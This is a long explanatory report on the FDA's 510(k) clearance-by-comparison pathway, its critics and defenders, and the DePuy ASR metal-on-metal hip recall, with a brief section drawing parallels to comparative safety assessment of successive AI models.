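# Clearing a product by comparison with an earlier one: the FDA's 510(k) pathway and the assessment of new AI models

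## How a medical device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one

Most medical devices that need review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To use it, a company must show that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, called the predicate device, rather than prove from scratch that the new device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it issues a 510(k) clearance. High-risk devices usually need premarket approval (PMA), a stricter route that requires the maker to supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

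AI developers use similar reasoning when they judge a new model by its similarity to one they have already assessed, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models accepts this reasoning under certain conditions. The device pathway is fifty years old, so there is a record of where comparison worked and where it failed.

### The 1976 law

Before 1976 the FDA generally did not review devices before they went on sale. Congress changed that with the Medical Device Amendments, enacted on May 28 of that year, which directed the agency to sort every type of device then on the market into three classes. Class I devices, such as stethoscopes, are kept safe enough by general controls, which include registration, good manufacturing practice and record-keeping. For Class II devices, such as CT scanners, general controls are not enough, but the FDA knows enough to add special controls, such as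 a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III is for devices that sustain life, matter greatly to health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk, and for which neither kind of control is enough. These devices, which include replacement heart valves, typically require premarket approval (PMA).

A device introduced after the law was passed fell into Class III automatically, however harmless it was, unless it was equivalent to a device already in a lower class. Section 510(k) required the maker to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device. If the agency found the device equivalent to an existing one, it put the new device in the same class, under the same requirements. Formally, a 510(k) review is therefore a decision about classification. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review requested by the FDA, says Congress saw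 the procedure as a "short-term expedient" for letting new products onto the market while the agency classified the old ones.

The stopgap stayed in use after it had served its original purpose. In 1990 Congress wrote the definition of substantial equivalence into the statute and allowed makers to cite devices that had arrived after 1976. This gave a firm legal footing to predicate chains, in which each device is cleared by comparison with the one before. A 1997 law exempted most Class I devices and some Class II devices from the 510(k) requirement. It also required the FDA to ask for no more than the "least burdensome" evidence when a device used new technology.

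Many chains of predicates go back to a device from before 1976. Advisory panels considered the risks of each type of these early devices and recommended a class for it, but neither the panels nor the FDA examined whether a particular maker's product was safe or worked. According to the Institute of Medicine, most predicates are either early devices or later ones that entered the market through 510(k), so its committee concluded that clearance is not a finding of safety. The committee also thought that long clinical use gives some confidence in the early devices, though no one had reviewed them systematically.

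Congress had reasons not to simply copy the rules for drugs. Changing a drug's molecule in effect creates a new drug, whereas device makers often make small changes to their products. Many devices are also used in so few patients that a large randomized trial may not be feasible, and a manufacturer may replace the version being tested before a long trial ends.

### The decision, step by step

Suppose a company has designed a metal plate that surgeons screw onto a broken forearm bone to hold it while it heals. Steel plates for the same purpose have been on sale for years. The new plate is thinner and made of a titanium alloy that, in this invented case, manufacturers have so far used only in hip implants. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's general guidance on the pathway, lays out the decision as a flowchart. The reviewer takes the questions in order, and the new device must pass the first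 four by comparison with a single predicate, the term for an earlier device used as the basis for comparison.

The reviewer first checks that the device can lawfully serve as a predicate. A device qualifies if it was on sale before May 28, 1976 and needs no PMA, if the FDA has moved it down from Class III, or if it has a 510(k) clearance. FDA training slides also list devices that entered the market through De Novo classification, the route for products without a predicate. A device does not qualify if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. The plate's maker could therefore name a steel plate from the 1980s or one the FDA cleared last spring.

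The FDA next considers intended use, which is the general purpose of the device. It is broader than the "indications for use", which name the disease or condition and the patients. If the steel plate is for breaks in the middle of a long bone and the new one is also for breaks near the ends, the indications differ, but both plates are intended to hold a broken long bone together. The FDA gives almost exactly this example. A plate for the spine would be harder to match, because a new place in the body can bring risks that the review of the forearm plate did not cover. The agency also describes a surgical tool, already cleared for destroying heart tissue, whose maker wanted to claim that it treats atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The technology was similar, but the new use required long, maze-like lines of scar tissue, with a greater danger of blocking the heart's own signals. Only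 a study of patient outcomes could show whether the treatment worked, so the FDA required a PMA. The agency ordinarily judges intended use from the maker's proposed labeling, so its decision depends heavily on how the label is worded.

At the third question, the reviewer compares the two devices' technology, including their materials, design and energy source. The new plate differs from its predicate in metal and thickness. New devices are rarely identical to their predicates, so this does not rule the plate out, but it does lead to a fourth question, whether the differences raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". A different question is one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. The reviewer would also have asked of the steel plate whether it would crack under load and whether the body would tolerate the metal, so the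 titanium plate passes, even though the answers may differ. A plate with a battery that sent current through the fracture to speed healing would probably fail at this point, because the effect of current on tissue was not a concern with a passive steel plate. In the FDA's own example, a laser replaces a mechanical instrument for dissecting embryos, and the reviewer has to ask about heat.

The maker cannot avoid these steps by citing the steel plate for the intended use and the hip implant for the alloy. The FDA calls this a "split predicate" and does not accept it. The maker can still use the hip implant later as a "reference device" to support its choice of test methods, but not to replace the predicate.

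The reviewer turns to performance data only after that, asking first whether the test methods are sound and then whether the results show the plate to be as safe and effective as its predicate. For a bone plate, the data would come from machines that bend it thousands of times and from laboratory tests of how tissue reacts to the alloy. In its draft guidance *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification Submissions* (2023), the FDA says that a new device with different technology can have a different balance of benefits and risks from its predicate and still count as equally safe and effective.

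The FDA first considers whether a description of the device is enough, which is true of very few submissions. It then considers whether bench tests are enough, followed by tests on animals or of compatibility with living tissue. It requests clinical data only when all of these are insufficient. In 2014 the FDA said this happened with less than 10 percent of the 510(k)s in its Office of Device Evaluation, which handled most kinds of device other than laboratory tests and imaging equipment. The FDA typically requests clinical data when a device has a different indication from its predicate, when it differs significantly in technology, or when laboratory tests can't reproduce how it is used. New software that changes how a monitor interprets a patient's body can also require testing on patients. The 2023 draft adds cases where a new or increased risk has been discovered in the predicate since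 its clearance.

The consequences of a refusal depend on its grounds. If the data are too thin, the maker can submit a new 510(k) with better data. If there is no predicate, the intended use is new, or the technology raises different questions, the device stays in Class III and cannot be cleared through a 510(k). The FDA reported in 2014 that a new intended use accounted for about a tenth of refusals. It also reported that it rarely refused a device because the technology raised different questions, although this test, the fourth question in the review, is meant to separate a modest change from a new kind of product. The usual grounds are therefore a missing predicate or weak data.

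### No predicate, or a change to one's own device

Without De Novo classification, even a low-risk device with no earlier device to compare it with would stay in Class III and need PMA. In a De Novo request, the maker asks the FDA to place the device in Class I or II, arguing that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Until 2012 a company could ask only after the FDA had rejected a 510(k) for the device; since then it has been able to apply directly. The FDA judges the device on its own evidence. If the agency grants the request, competitors can cite the device as a predicate in their own 510(k) submissions.

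Most new versions of a device come from the company that already sells the old one. Federal rules require a new 510(k) when a change to a cleared device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or when the company makes a major change to its intended use. For other changes, the company files nothing and keeps a written justification in its own records. The Special 510(k), which dates from 1998, requires less than a full submission. The company compares the new version with its own cleared device, tests the change under its own design procedures and sends the FDA summaries instead of complete test reports, which allows a faster decision.

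Changes to approved devices go through a parallel system of PMA supplements. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* sorts these by size of change. A "panel-track" supplement covers a significant change in design or performance, or a new indication, that needs substantial clinical data. A "180-day" supplement covers other significant changes, to things such as materials, software or labeling. A "real-time" supplement covers minor changes, which the company and the agency review together in a meeting. For some software, the FDA can also agree to a plan of changes in advance. So even on the strict route, the full examination mostly happens once, and later versions build on it.

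### How many, how fast and at what price

About two-thirds of the devices that enter the US market are exempt from review beforehand. By the Institute of Medicine's count in 2011, about a third came through 510(k) and 1 percent through PMA. Current figures also show far more devices coming through 510(k) than through PMA. The fees below are from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page and apply to fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The numbers of authorizations are approximate and come from a consultancy's search of FDA databases, reported in Emergo by UL's *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities*. The remaining rows are from the report to Congress.

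| | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fee, fiscal 2027 | $28,653 | $191,020 | $636,732 |
| Goal for the FDA's own review | 90 days | 150 days | 180 days (320 with an advisory committee) |
| Goal for average total time, fiscal 2025 | 112 days | none | 285 days |
| Submissions counted, fiscal 2025 | 3,465 | 57 | 77 (includes panel-track supplements) |
| Authorizations in 2025 | 3,238 | 27 | 41 |

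Emergo by UL also found 2,210 PMA supplements in 2025, more than fifty for every original approval.

The first of the two time goals counts only the days a submission is under review at the agency, while the second also counts the time the maker spends answering questions. Of the fiscal 2024 510(k)s that had reached a decision or run past their deadline, the FDA had decided 99 percent within its 90 days, but it still missed the goal for total time, then 124 days. Actual averages have at times been much longer than these targets. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, cite an industry-linked analysis that put the average after 2007 at 4.5 months for a 510(k) and 27 months for a PMA, though they warn that it was not peer reviewed and that its methods are obscure.

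Their review also reproduces a count for 2003 to 2007 by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Makers filed 13,199 510(k) submissions for Class I and II devices, and the FDA cleared 90 percent. They also filed 342 for Class III devices, and the FDA cleared 67 percent. The law allowed Class III device types that dated from before 1976 to use 510(k) until the FDA formally called for PMAs. Makers filed 217 original PMAs, and the FDA approved 78 percent.

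The PMA fee is about 22 times the 510(k) fee, but the greater expense is usually the clinical evidence. That evidence is not always strong. Kramer and colleagues describe a study of 78 heart and vascular devices that the FDA approved through PMA between 2000 and 2007. About two-thirds of the applications rested on a single clinical study, and only 27 percent of all the studies were randomized. PMA is a more demanding review than 510(k), but an approval can still rest on data from a few hundred patients.

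### The same choice for AI models

Developers of large AI models also release their products in series. A company may follow a new model within months with a retrained version, a cheaper one or one with added tools, and each time it has to decide what to test again. A full round of safety testing can involve specialists in biology or computer security, outside testers and long trials of the model working unsupervised, which costs money and delays the release. If the new version seems close to the last, the developer has a reason to rely on the earlier results. Closeness is harder to judge for a model than for a bone plate, though. An engineer can list a plate's alloy and thickness, but a developer has to run at least some tests to find out how retraining has changed a model's behavior.

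There are two ways to judge such a release. In an absolute assessment, such as PMA, the assessor compares the product with a fixed standard of acceptable risk. In a comparative assessment, such as a 510(k) review, the assessor checks whether the product is no worse than a reference product. A comparative assessment is usually cheaper, and it can support a conclusion about absolute risk if someone has already measured the reference product against a fixed standard and the differences since then are small or well understood. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives someone building a weapon no more help than the previous model did. Whether that amount of help is acceptable depends on what the developer established about the previous model or, if that model also passed only by comparison, about the one before it.

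## The Institute of Medicine's 2011 report and the replies to it

By 2009 consumer groups were arguing that the 510(k) pathway let unsafe devices onto the market, while manufacturers complained that it had become slow and hard to predict. The FDA started an internal review in September 2009 and commissioned an outside one from the Institute of Medicine, an independent nonprofit that advises the government on health. David Challoner, a physician, chaired the institute's committee. The FDA asked the committee whether the pathway protected patients and promoted innovation as well as it could and, if not, what Congress or the agency should change. The committee published its report on July 29, 2011, and recommended replacing the pathway.

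### Why the committee thought clearance could not screen for safety

The FDA described the purpose of 510(k) as providing safe and effective devices and encouraging innovation, but the Institute of Medicine committee found neither purpose in the statute. Because the statute requires only substantial equivalence, a clearance means only that the device is as safe and effective as its predicate.

The value of that finding depends on what anyone knows about the predicate. The panels that classified pre-1976 devices looked only at types of device, so they could put steel bone plates in Class II without asking whether one company's plates tended to crack. If the FDA later found a 1985 plate equivalent to one of that company's, and a 1995 plate equivalent to the 1985 one, it would have compared three plates without establishing how safe any of them was. Only a minority of predicates have better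 evidence behind them, because they went through De Novo review themselves or because the FDA approved them through PMA before moving them down to Class II.

The report concluded that 510(k) could not reliably screen devices for safety, and that no adjustment would change this while the test remained "substantial equivalence to any previously cleared device". Better laboratory tests or more reviewers would make the comparison more accurate, but the FDA would still be comparing the new device with a predicate of unknown safety. Because the conclusion is about a test that accepts "any" cleared device, it leaves open a system in which only devices with good evidence of their own could serve as predicates. The committee did not pursue that option and recommended no specific changes to 510(k).

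It also described why a bad predicate is hard to remove. A clearance binds the FDA in later decisions, so an unsafe device can serve as a predicate until the agency rescinds the clearance or takes the device off the market. In 2011 the FDA had no systematic way to find such devices because its data systems could not trace the history of its 510(k) decisions.

In fiscal 2005 to 2007, about 15 percent of the Class II and Class III submissions that the FDA decided involved new technology, and the agency cleared 99.5 percent of those. That rate alone does not prove that reviewers were lax, because it excludes submissions that never reached a decision, and companies have little reason to file when they expect a refusal.

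### The same distinction in *Medtronic v. Lohr*

The committee cited a Supreme Court case for its reading of what a clearance means. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, over the design of the lead, the wire that connects a pacemaker to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through 510(k) in 1982. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from the federal ones, and Medtronic argued that a damages award under state law would impose such a requirement.

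In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court let the design claim go ahead. The FDA had only found the lead equivalent to others already on sale and had not required it to take any particular form, so a state court ruling on the design's safety would not contradict a federal judgment. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Court held that a PMA blocks many such lawsuits, because in a PMA the FDA reviews the safety of the device itself.

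Both cases were about who may sue, and the Court did not have to decide how well 510(k) protects patients. The committee's argument also does not depend on them, because the definition Congress enacted in 1990 still relies on comparison. It requires a device with different technology to be "as safe and effective as a legally marketed device".

### The recommendation and its limits

The committee wanted an integrated premarket and postmarket framework that would give reasonable assurance of a device's safety and effectiveness before it went on sale and for as long as it was in use. It did not design one because it thought no one yet had the information needed. Under its plan, the FDA would first gather that information, and Congress would then legislate.

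The committee suggested that the FDA start with a pilot program based on De Novo review. The agency might clear some devices on condition that the maker kept following patients after the sale. Comparison with existing devices could remain part of the evidence. The committee noted that other countries with strong device markets did not use equivalence to a predicate as their standard. It also wanted steady funding to monitor devices already in use, because at the time the FDA could spend company fees only on work done before a device went on sale.

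The committee argued that the FDA's monitoring was too weak to support confident conclusions about whether cleared devices were safe and effective. It wrote that it was "not suggesting that all, many, or even any" cleared devices were unsafe or ineffective, and it saw no public-health crisis. Supporters of 510(k) pointed to the small number of serious recalls and critics to well-publicized failures, but the committee thought that recalls were a poor measure of safety and that press reports could not be generalized to the whole program.

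### The first replies

On the day the report was published, Jeffrey Shuren, who directed the FDA's device center, said that 510(k) "should not be eliminated" but that the agency was open to proposals for improving it (National Law Review, 2011). The FDA already had its own plan of 25 reforms. It had decided to carry out 18 and had sent the seven most disputed to the committee for advice. One would have clarified when a device should stop being available as a predicate, another would have defined the FDA's power to rescind a clearance, and a third would have created a "Class IIb" of devices that typically needed clinical data. The committee replied that the request had come too late for it to study the seven fully, so the FDA got no detailed advice on the proposals that would have done most to control which devices could serve as predicates.

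Shuren's statement did not address the committee's reasoning. The FDA answered more fully in its 2014 guidance on the pathway, where it said it relies in part on its earlier determination that there is reasonable assurance of the predicate's safety and effectiveness. This is a good answer for a predicate that went through De Novo review, because the FDA examined that device on its own evidence. For most other predicates, the earlier determination was either another comparison or a panel's judgment about a whole type of device, which is the gap the committee had described.

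According to the National Law Review, the report had a largely critical reception. The industry had already criticized the FDA, on different grounds from the committee's. Several studies, some published by device and venture-capital associations, blamed the way the FDA ran the program and said that unpredictable reviews were driving away investors. They measured the damage mainly by how easily and quickly devices reached the market compared with Europe. The committee did not accept speed as a measure of innovation, which it defined as improving the quality or efficiency of health care or access to it. It concluded that no one had the data to tell whether 510(k) helped innovation or held it back.

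The industry could be right about delays without weakening the committee's argument, because even a fast and predictable comparison doesn't establish how safe the predicate is. The complaint is a stronger objection to the committee's recommendation, since companies that already found the FDA hard to predict would have had to wait years for a replacement that nobody had designed.

The report also had supporters. In *Public Citizen Applauds IOM's Findings and Recommendations on 510(k) Medical Device Clearance*, Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen urged the FDA to stop trying to repair the pathway and to move quickly to a new one.

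### Shapiro's defense of comparison

In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro argued in detail for keeping 510(k). He thought the committee had described a program that no longer existed. The FDA cleared the lead in the *Lohr* case in 1982, when a submission could be a short written description. In 1990 Congress defined substantial equivalence and confirmed that the FDA could demand clinical data. By 2014 submissions could run to thousands of pages, and the FDA used a 25-page checklist to decide whether to accept one for review. Shapiro also rejected the Supreme Court's figure of 20 hours for a typical review as out of date, since it came from testimony given in 1987.

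He is right that reviewers now examine a great deal of safety evidence, which a reader of the committee's main conclusion alone might not realize. But the committee did discuss the 1990 law, including the power to ask for clinical data. It argued that the FDA uses the data to decide whether the new device is as safe as its predicate. Even extensive test results can show that without showing how safe the predicate was.

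Shapiro replies that the comparison shows two things. The first is that the new device belongs to a type that the FDA has placed in Class I or II, and by law a type belongs there only if regulatory controls can give reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. The second is that the device is no worse than another of the same type. In his view, the two findings together meet the same legal standard as a PMA, with less evidence because the risk is lower.

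This is the strongest legal answer to the committee, but it depends on how well the FDA originally judged the device type and on the controls for that type. Shapiro accepts that the early panels generally did not consider specific products in detail. The committee found that the FDA had issued no special controls or performance standards for the vast majority of Class II device types. In June 2014, Shapiro searched the FDA's guidance database and found 481 draft and final documents on special controls. The agency then had 2,759 product codes for Class II devices. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one document can cover several codes, but they give little reason to think the committee was wrong. Shapiro adds that the usual special control is guidance on what a 510(k) submission should contain. Such guidance can make the comparison more thorough, but it is hardly a separate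 safeguard.

His practical argument is better. Most new devices differ from older ones in only a few respects, so he thinks testing should focus on those differences. If a company has already shown that a new feature does no harm, a competitor adding a similar feature should have to prove only that its version is no worse. In a PMA the FDA may not use one company's data to assess another company's device without permission, so each applicant has to produce its own evidence. A PMA reviewer also has to agree with the applicant on what result is good enough, which can take much of the review when there is no earlier device to refer to.

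Shapiro says this works because the safety of most Class I and II devices can be divided into parts, such as electrical safety, sterility and mechanical strength, which engineers can test separately. That seems reasonable for a bone plate but is less convincing where a change in one part affects the others in ways that show up only after years in the body.

Shapiro considered the committee's worry about devices from before 1976 "theoretical at best". Shapiro argued that doctors had used these types of device for 38 years, that manufacturers had to report injuries and recalls, and that the FDA and the people using the devices would know if there were a crisis. The committee had itself accepted that long use gives some confidence. But it had also found that the reporting system often missed harm, and if so, the absence of a visible crisis is weak evidence. Shapiro also said that manufacturers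 had improved the technology substantially since 1976. The more they changed it, the less we can learn about the new devices from the old ones' record. This mattered for metal-on-metal hips and surgical mesh, the subjects of the next two sections.

Shapiro compares the pathway to common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions. Companies can look up past clearances and predict what the FDA will ask for, and old predicates fall out of use as technology advances. In 200 clearances he sampled from 2013 and 2014, the makers cited 393 predicates with a median age of 53 months, although the oldest was more than 29 years old. Companies choose recent predicates because they must supply more data when a new device differs more from its predicate.

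Common law also needs a way to overrule bad decisions. Shapiro reports that the FDA had rescinded about 100 clearances since the program began, mostly by agreement with the company. The agency can also move a whole type of device into Class III when new evidence shows a greater risk. Soon after he wrote, a federal appeals court ruled in *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014) that the FDA could not simply rescind a clearance it later considered a mistake and had to use the formal procedure for reclassifying the device.

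Shapiro did propose one reform, which was for the FDA to publish its reviewers' memoranda for all devices, as its office for laboratory tests and imaging equipment already did. Companies write the public summaries of 510(k) decisions themselves, and he found these summaries vague about testing and hard to search. If companies cannot see why the FDA cleared a predicate, they lose some of the predictability that he values in the system, and outsiders cannot check how good the predicate was.

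### Attempts to improve the choice of predicate

In November 2018 the FDA announced that it wanted manufacturers to use more recent predicates. It considered listing on its website cleared devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to inform the public and encourage companies to choose newer ones.

The plan would have missed much of the problem the committee described. A device cleared in 2018 by comparison with one from 2014 would have stayed off the list, even if the chain behind it ran back to 1976 and no one had ever assessed any device in that chain on its own evidence. The FDA dropped the focus on age after public comment, but for a different reason. An older implant may have years of safety data that a newer one lacks, while a recent software predicate is more likely to have modern security features.

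The FDA also tried to reduce its reliance on direct comparison. Its Safety and Performance Based Pathway, set out in final guidance in 2019, lets makers of certain well-understood devices, such as urinary catheters and bone screws, show that a device meets FDA-published performance levels instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. They must still name a predicate, and the new device must have the same intended use and raise no different questions of safety. The FDA bases the levels on what devices already on the market achieve, so the legal test is still substantial equivalence.

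With a published performance level, unlike a chain of comparisons, performance cannot slip a little with each new generation. But the level must be kept current. Shapiro warned in 2014 that standards written by committees tend toward the lowest common denominator and start to go out of date as soon as they are adopted. The approach therefore suits simple, mature devices best.

The FDA returned to predicates in September 2023. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance, recommends that a company first list the devices that could legally serve as its predicate and then choose among them by four criteria:

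- The FDA cleared the predicate on the basis of well-established test methods.
- The predicate has continued to perform safely and as expected in use.
- It has no unresolved safety problem arising from its design or the way people use it.
- It has not been the subject of a recall caused by its design.

For example, if reports show that the batteries of one infusion pump often fail and injure people, the maker of a new pump should look for a different predicate. If there isn't one, the maker should explain how the new pump avoids the problem. The maker should also describe its choice of predicate in the public summary of its submission.

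This reform comes closest to addressing the committee's objection, since it asks companies to consider how good the predicate is. But it is only advice, and the FDA states that the draft does not change the legal standard. A company may still cite a predicate with a design-related recall if the predicate is still legally on the market. The criteria also depend on injury reports and recall records, which the committee had found too incomplete to show how safe devices are, so a predicate with a clean record may be safe or may have failures that no one reported.

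More than two years later, the guidance was still a draft. The FDA had issued it together with drafts on clinical data and on evidence for implants. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists all three under the heading "Under Construction", below the two lists of documents that the agency intended to publish that year. The FDA says on its web page for these lists that it will develop such documents as resources permit. Resources were short because the device center was still rebuilding its staff in 2026 after layoffs in 2025, according to *Tarver*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The FDA published its priorities for fiscal 2027 on October 1, 2026. Guidance on AI-enabled devices, generative AI and surgical robots is among the most urgent, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

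### What Congress has done

Congress has not replaced substantial equivalence, and the 1990 definition still applies. A 2012 law let the FDA reclassify device types by order, which is quicker than writing a regulation. This helped with one of the committee's smaller requests, that the agency finish dealing with the 25 high-risk device types from before 1976 that could still use 510(k). But the law also made the FDA withdraw draft guidance that would probably have required new 510(k)s for more changes to existing devices. The agency had issued that guidance two days before the committee reported.

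The next opportunity is the renewal of the user fees that companies pay for reviews. Congress considers the renewal every five years and has used it before to change device law. Holland & Knight's *FDA Releases Draft Commitments Letter For Medical Devices Review, Public Meeting Scheduled* (2026) describes the draft agreement between the FDA and industry for fiscal 2028 to 2032, which largely keeps the existing review timelines. The draft also includes changes to De Novo requests, according to RAPS's *Experts offer insights on de novo requests, MDUFA VI changes*. The health secretary must send the final agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027.

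## The metal-on-metal hip implant

In August 2010 DePuy Orthopaedics, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled an artificial hip called the ASR. Surgeons had implanted it in about 93,000 patients worldwide, 8,000 of them in Britain, according to Hibbert's *Inside story*. In the United States the hip had reached the market through 510(k) without a clinical trial. The case is a good test of the Institute of Medicine's argument because researchers have traced the hip's predicates back to before 1976 and national registries have recorded how often it failed.

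### The device and the injury

A total hip replacement has a stem fixed in the thighbone, a ball on top of the stem, and a cup in the pelvis in which the ball turns. Many designs line the cup with polyethylene, a plastic that sheds particles as it wears. Around 2000, several manufacturers returned to an older design in which a metal ball turns directly against a metal cup. A one-piece metal cup leaves room for a larger ball, which is less likely to slip out of the cup. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems* lists a lower risk of dislocation among the benefits of these hips.

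The ASR (articular surface replacement) had a one-piece cup of cobalt-chromium alloy with a porous outer coating for bone to grow into. DePuy also made a resurfacing version, which capped the worn end of the thighbone instead of replacing it. Doctors often call the total hip the ASR XL, but in the FDA's files that name covers only the largest sizes.

As the patient walks, the two metal surfaces rub together and release tiny particles of cobalt and chromium. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, high levels of these metals in the blood are associated with inflammation around the joint and possibly with neurological and hormonal symptoms. A hip could also be failing without causing pain. The usual remedy is revision, a second operation to replace the implant. DePuy's recall notice advised doctors to consider scans or blood tests for patients who had symptoms or a steeply angled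 cup, and to consider revision if a scan showed fluid, a mass of tissue or a soft-tissue reaction.

### The chain of comparisons

DePuy applied to sell the total hip in March 2004, and the FDA cleared it on August 5, 2005. DePuy's *510(k) Summary* (2005) lists three predicates: the company's own Pinnacle line of metal-on-metal cup liners, a large version of Wright Medical's Transcend hip, and the Ultima, a ball with adapter sleeves for attaching it to a stem.

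Wright had tested the original Transcend in patients. That hip had a metal shell, a separate metal liner, and balls 28 to 36 millimeters across. In a summary republished by the consultancy Innolitics, Wright reported that the hip's survival after two years was "no worse than" that of an earlier group of metal-on-metal hips. The result excludes one hospital where survival was much poorer, which Wright attributed to problems with surgical technique.

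A year later Wright replaced the two-piece cup with a single piece of metal and enlarged the balls to between 38 and 54 millimeters. Wright did not report a new trial. According to Innolitics' *Metal Transcend Articulation System (Larger Sizes)*, Wright argued that the materials, design features and reported wear rates were equivalent, so it expected similar clinical success. The FDA agreed, and DePuy could then cite the larger Transcend when seeking clearance for its own hip.

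The Ultima was for a different operation, partial hip replacement, in which the surgeon leaves the patient's socket in place and the metal ball moves against natural cartilage. According to Innolitics' *Ultima Unipolar Head and Adapter Sleeves*, the maker offered the Ultima for patients with healthy sockets. Experience with it could help show that a sleeve would hold a large ball on its stem, but not how much metal the ball would shed inside a metal cup.

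In 2008 DePuy applied to add still larger sizes. It cited seven predicates, among them the 2005 ASR, the larger Transcend and the Ultima, and told the FDA that it was only adding cup sizes. The application contained no clinical data, according to Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*. The FDA cleared these sizes on July 2, 86 days after receiving the application.

| Cleared | Device | Cup | Ball diameter | Evidence from patients |
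|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Ultima | None (patient's own socket) | 38–63 mm | None |
| 2001 | Transcend | Metal shell and metal liner | 28–36 mm | Two-year trial |
| 2002 | Transcend, larger sizes | One piece of metal | 38–54 mm | The earlier Transcend trial |
| 2005 | ASR | One piece of metal | 39–55 mm | None in the public summary |
| 2008 | ASR XL sizes | One piece of metal | 57–63 mm | None |

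Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the 2008 clearance back through the FDA's files. They found 95 devices spanning more than five decades, including 52 cups and 15 balls and sleeves. The metal-on-metal part of this ancestry went back to three hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because, according to the article, they needed revision much more often than other hips.

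The evidence on the McKee-Farrar is mixed. *Long-term survival of McKee-Farrar total hip prostheses* (2002) followed 153 of these hips, implanted by one surgeon, and estimated that 84 percent survived for 20 years. One surgeon's patients may not be typical, but the result suggests that not every metal-on-metal hip was bad. It also shows that we can infer little about a particular design just from knowing that it is metal-on-metal.

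Ardaugh and colleagues identified three main features in the XL sizes: the porous surface, the metal-on-metal joint and the very large ball. DePuy had cited different predicates for each feature, and no single predicate had all three. Most of the predicates for the porous surface were not metal-on-metal hips, and some of those for the large ball were partial replacements. The one metal-on-metal hip then in use with good clinical evidence, the original Metasul, had a layer of plastic inside its cup and balls no larger than 32 millimeters.

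The claim that no earlier hip combined a large ball with a one-piece metal cup depends partly on the exact sizes. The 2005 ASR already had a porous, one-piece metal cup, and its largest ball was only two millimeters smaller than the smallest XL ball. The larger Transcend had a similar arrangement. These hips differed more from the ones that had good evidence from patients. Wright's trial covered a two-piece cup with small balls, and the Ultima's large balls had no metal cup. By 2005 DePuy had a design that combined the large ball with the one-piece cup, but the evidence came from devices that lacked at least one of those features.

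The FDA's current ban on split predicates would probably not have prevented this clearance, because DePuy could have named the larger Transcend as its only predicate. That version was already a total hip with a large ball and a one-piece metal cup.

### The failure and the recall

Australia and Britain keep national registries of joint replacements, which show how often each model needs revision. The Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007, apparently for the resurfacing version. It reported the same problem in the total hip in September 2008, two months after the FDA cleared the XL sizes. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported a revision rate of about 13 percent for the total hip after five years. Ardaugh and colleagues note that this was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined.

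After adjusting for age and sex, the Australian analysis found that between nine months and a year after surgery, patients with the ASR needed revision 2.62 times as often as those with conventional hips, and that the gap widened later. The adjustment matters because registry patients are not randomly assigned to their implants, and younger, more active people may wear out any hip sooner.

Metal-on-metal hips also did badly as a group. *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* analyzed 402,051 operations in England and Wales, including 31,171 with stemmed metal-on-metal hips. For men aged 60 with these hips, the estimated five-year revision rate was 3.2 percent with a 28-millimeter ball and 5.1 percent with a 52-millimeter one. A larger ball, which makers had promoted as protection against dislocation, thus made revision more likely in metal-on-metal hips. For younger women,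 the rate was 6.1 percent with a 46-millimeter metal-on-metal hip, compared with 1.6 percent with a 28-millimeter metal ball in a plastic-lined cup. The ASR's 13 percent is higher still, which suggests that its design added to the problem, though the figures come from different groups of patients.

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR XL Acetabular Cup System* (2011) dates the start of the recall to August 23, 2010. The agency classified the recall as Class II, below the most serious category, and attributed it to the device's design. The record is for the 68-millimeter cup from the 2008 clearance and lists only 46 in distribution. The largest sizes were evidently rare, and most American patients probably had a hip from the 2005 clearance.

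### Whether a trial would have caught it

Ardaugh and colleagues write that a clinical trial might have identified the high revision rate. We can estimate how large it would have had to be. Suppose a trial gives half its patients the ASR and half an ordinary hip. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares who need revision in each group. The usual approximation for the number of patients in each group is

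$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of reporting one where none exists. With revision rates of 13 and 3 percent after five years, the formula gives about 110 patients per group. A two-year trial would need about 300 per group if revisions were spread evenly over the five years. In practice it would need more, because the ASR's record worsened with time and some patients would drop out. A trial of this size is feasible, though it would have delayed the hip by several years.

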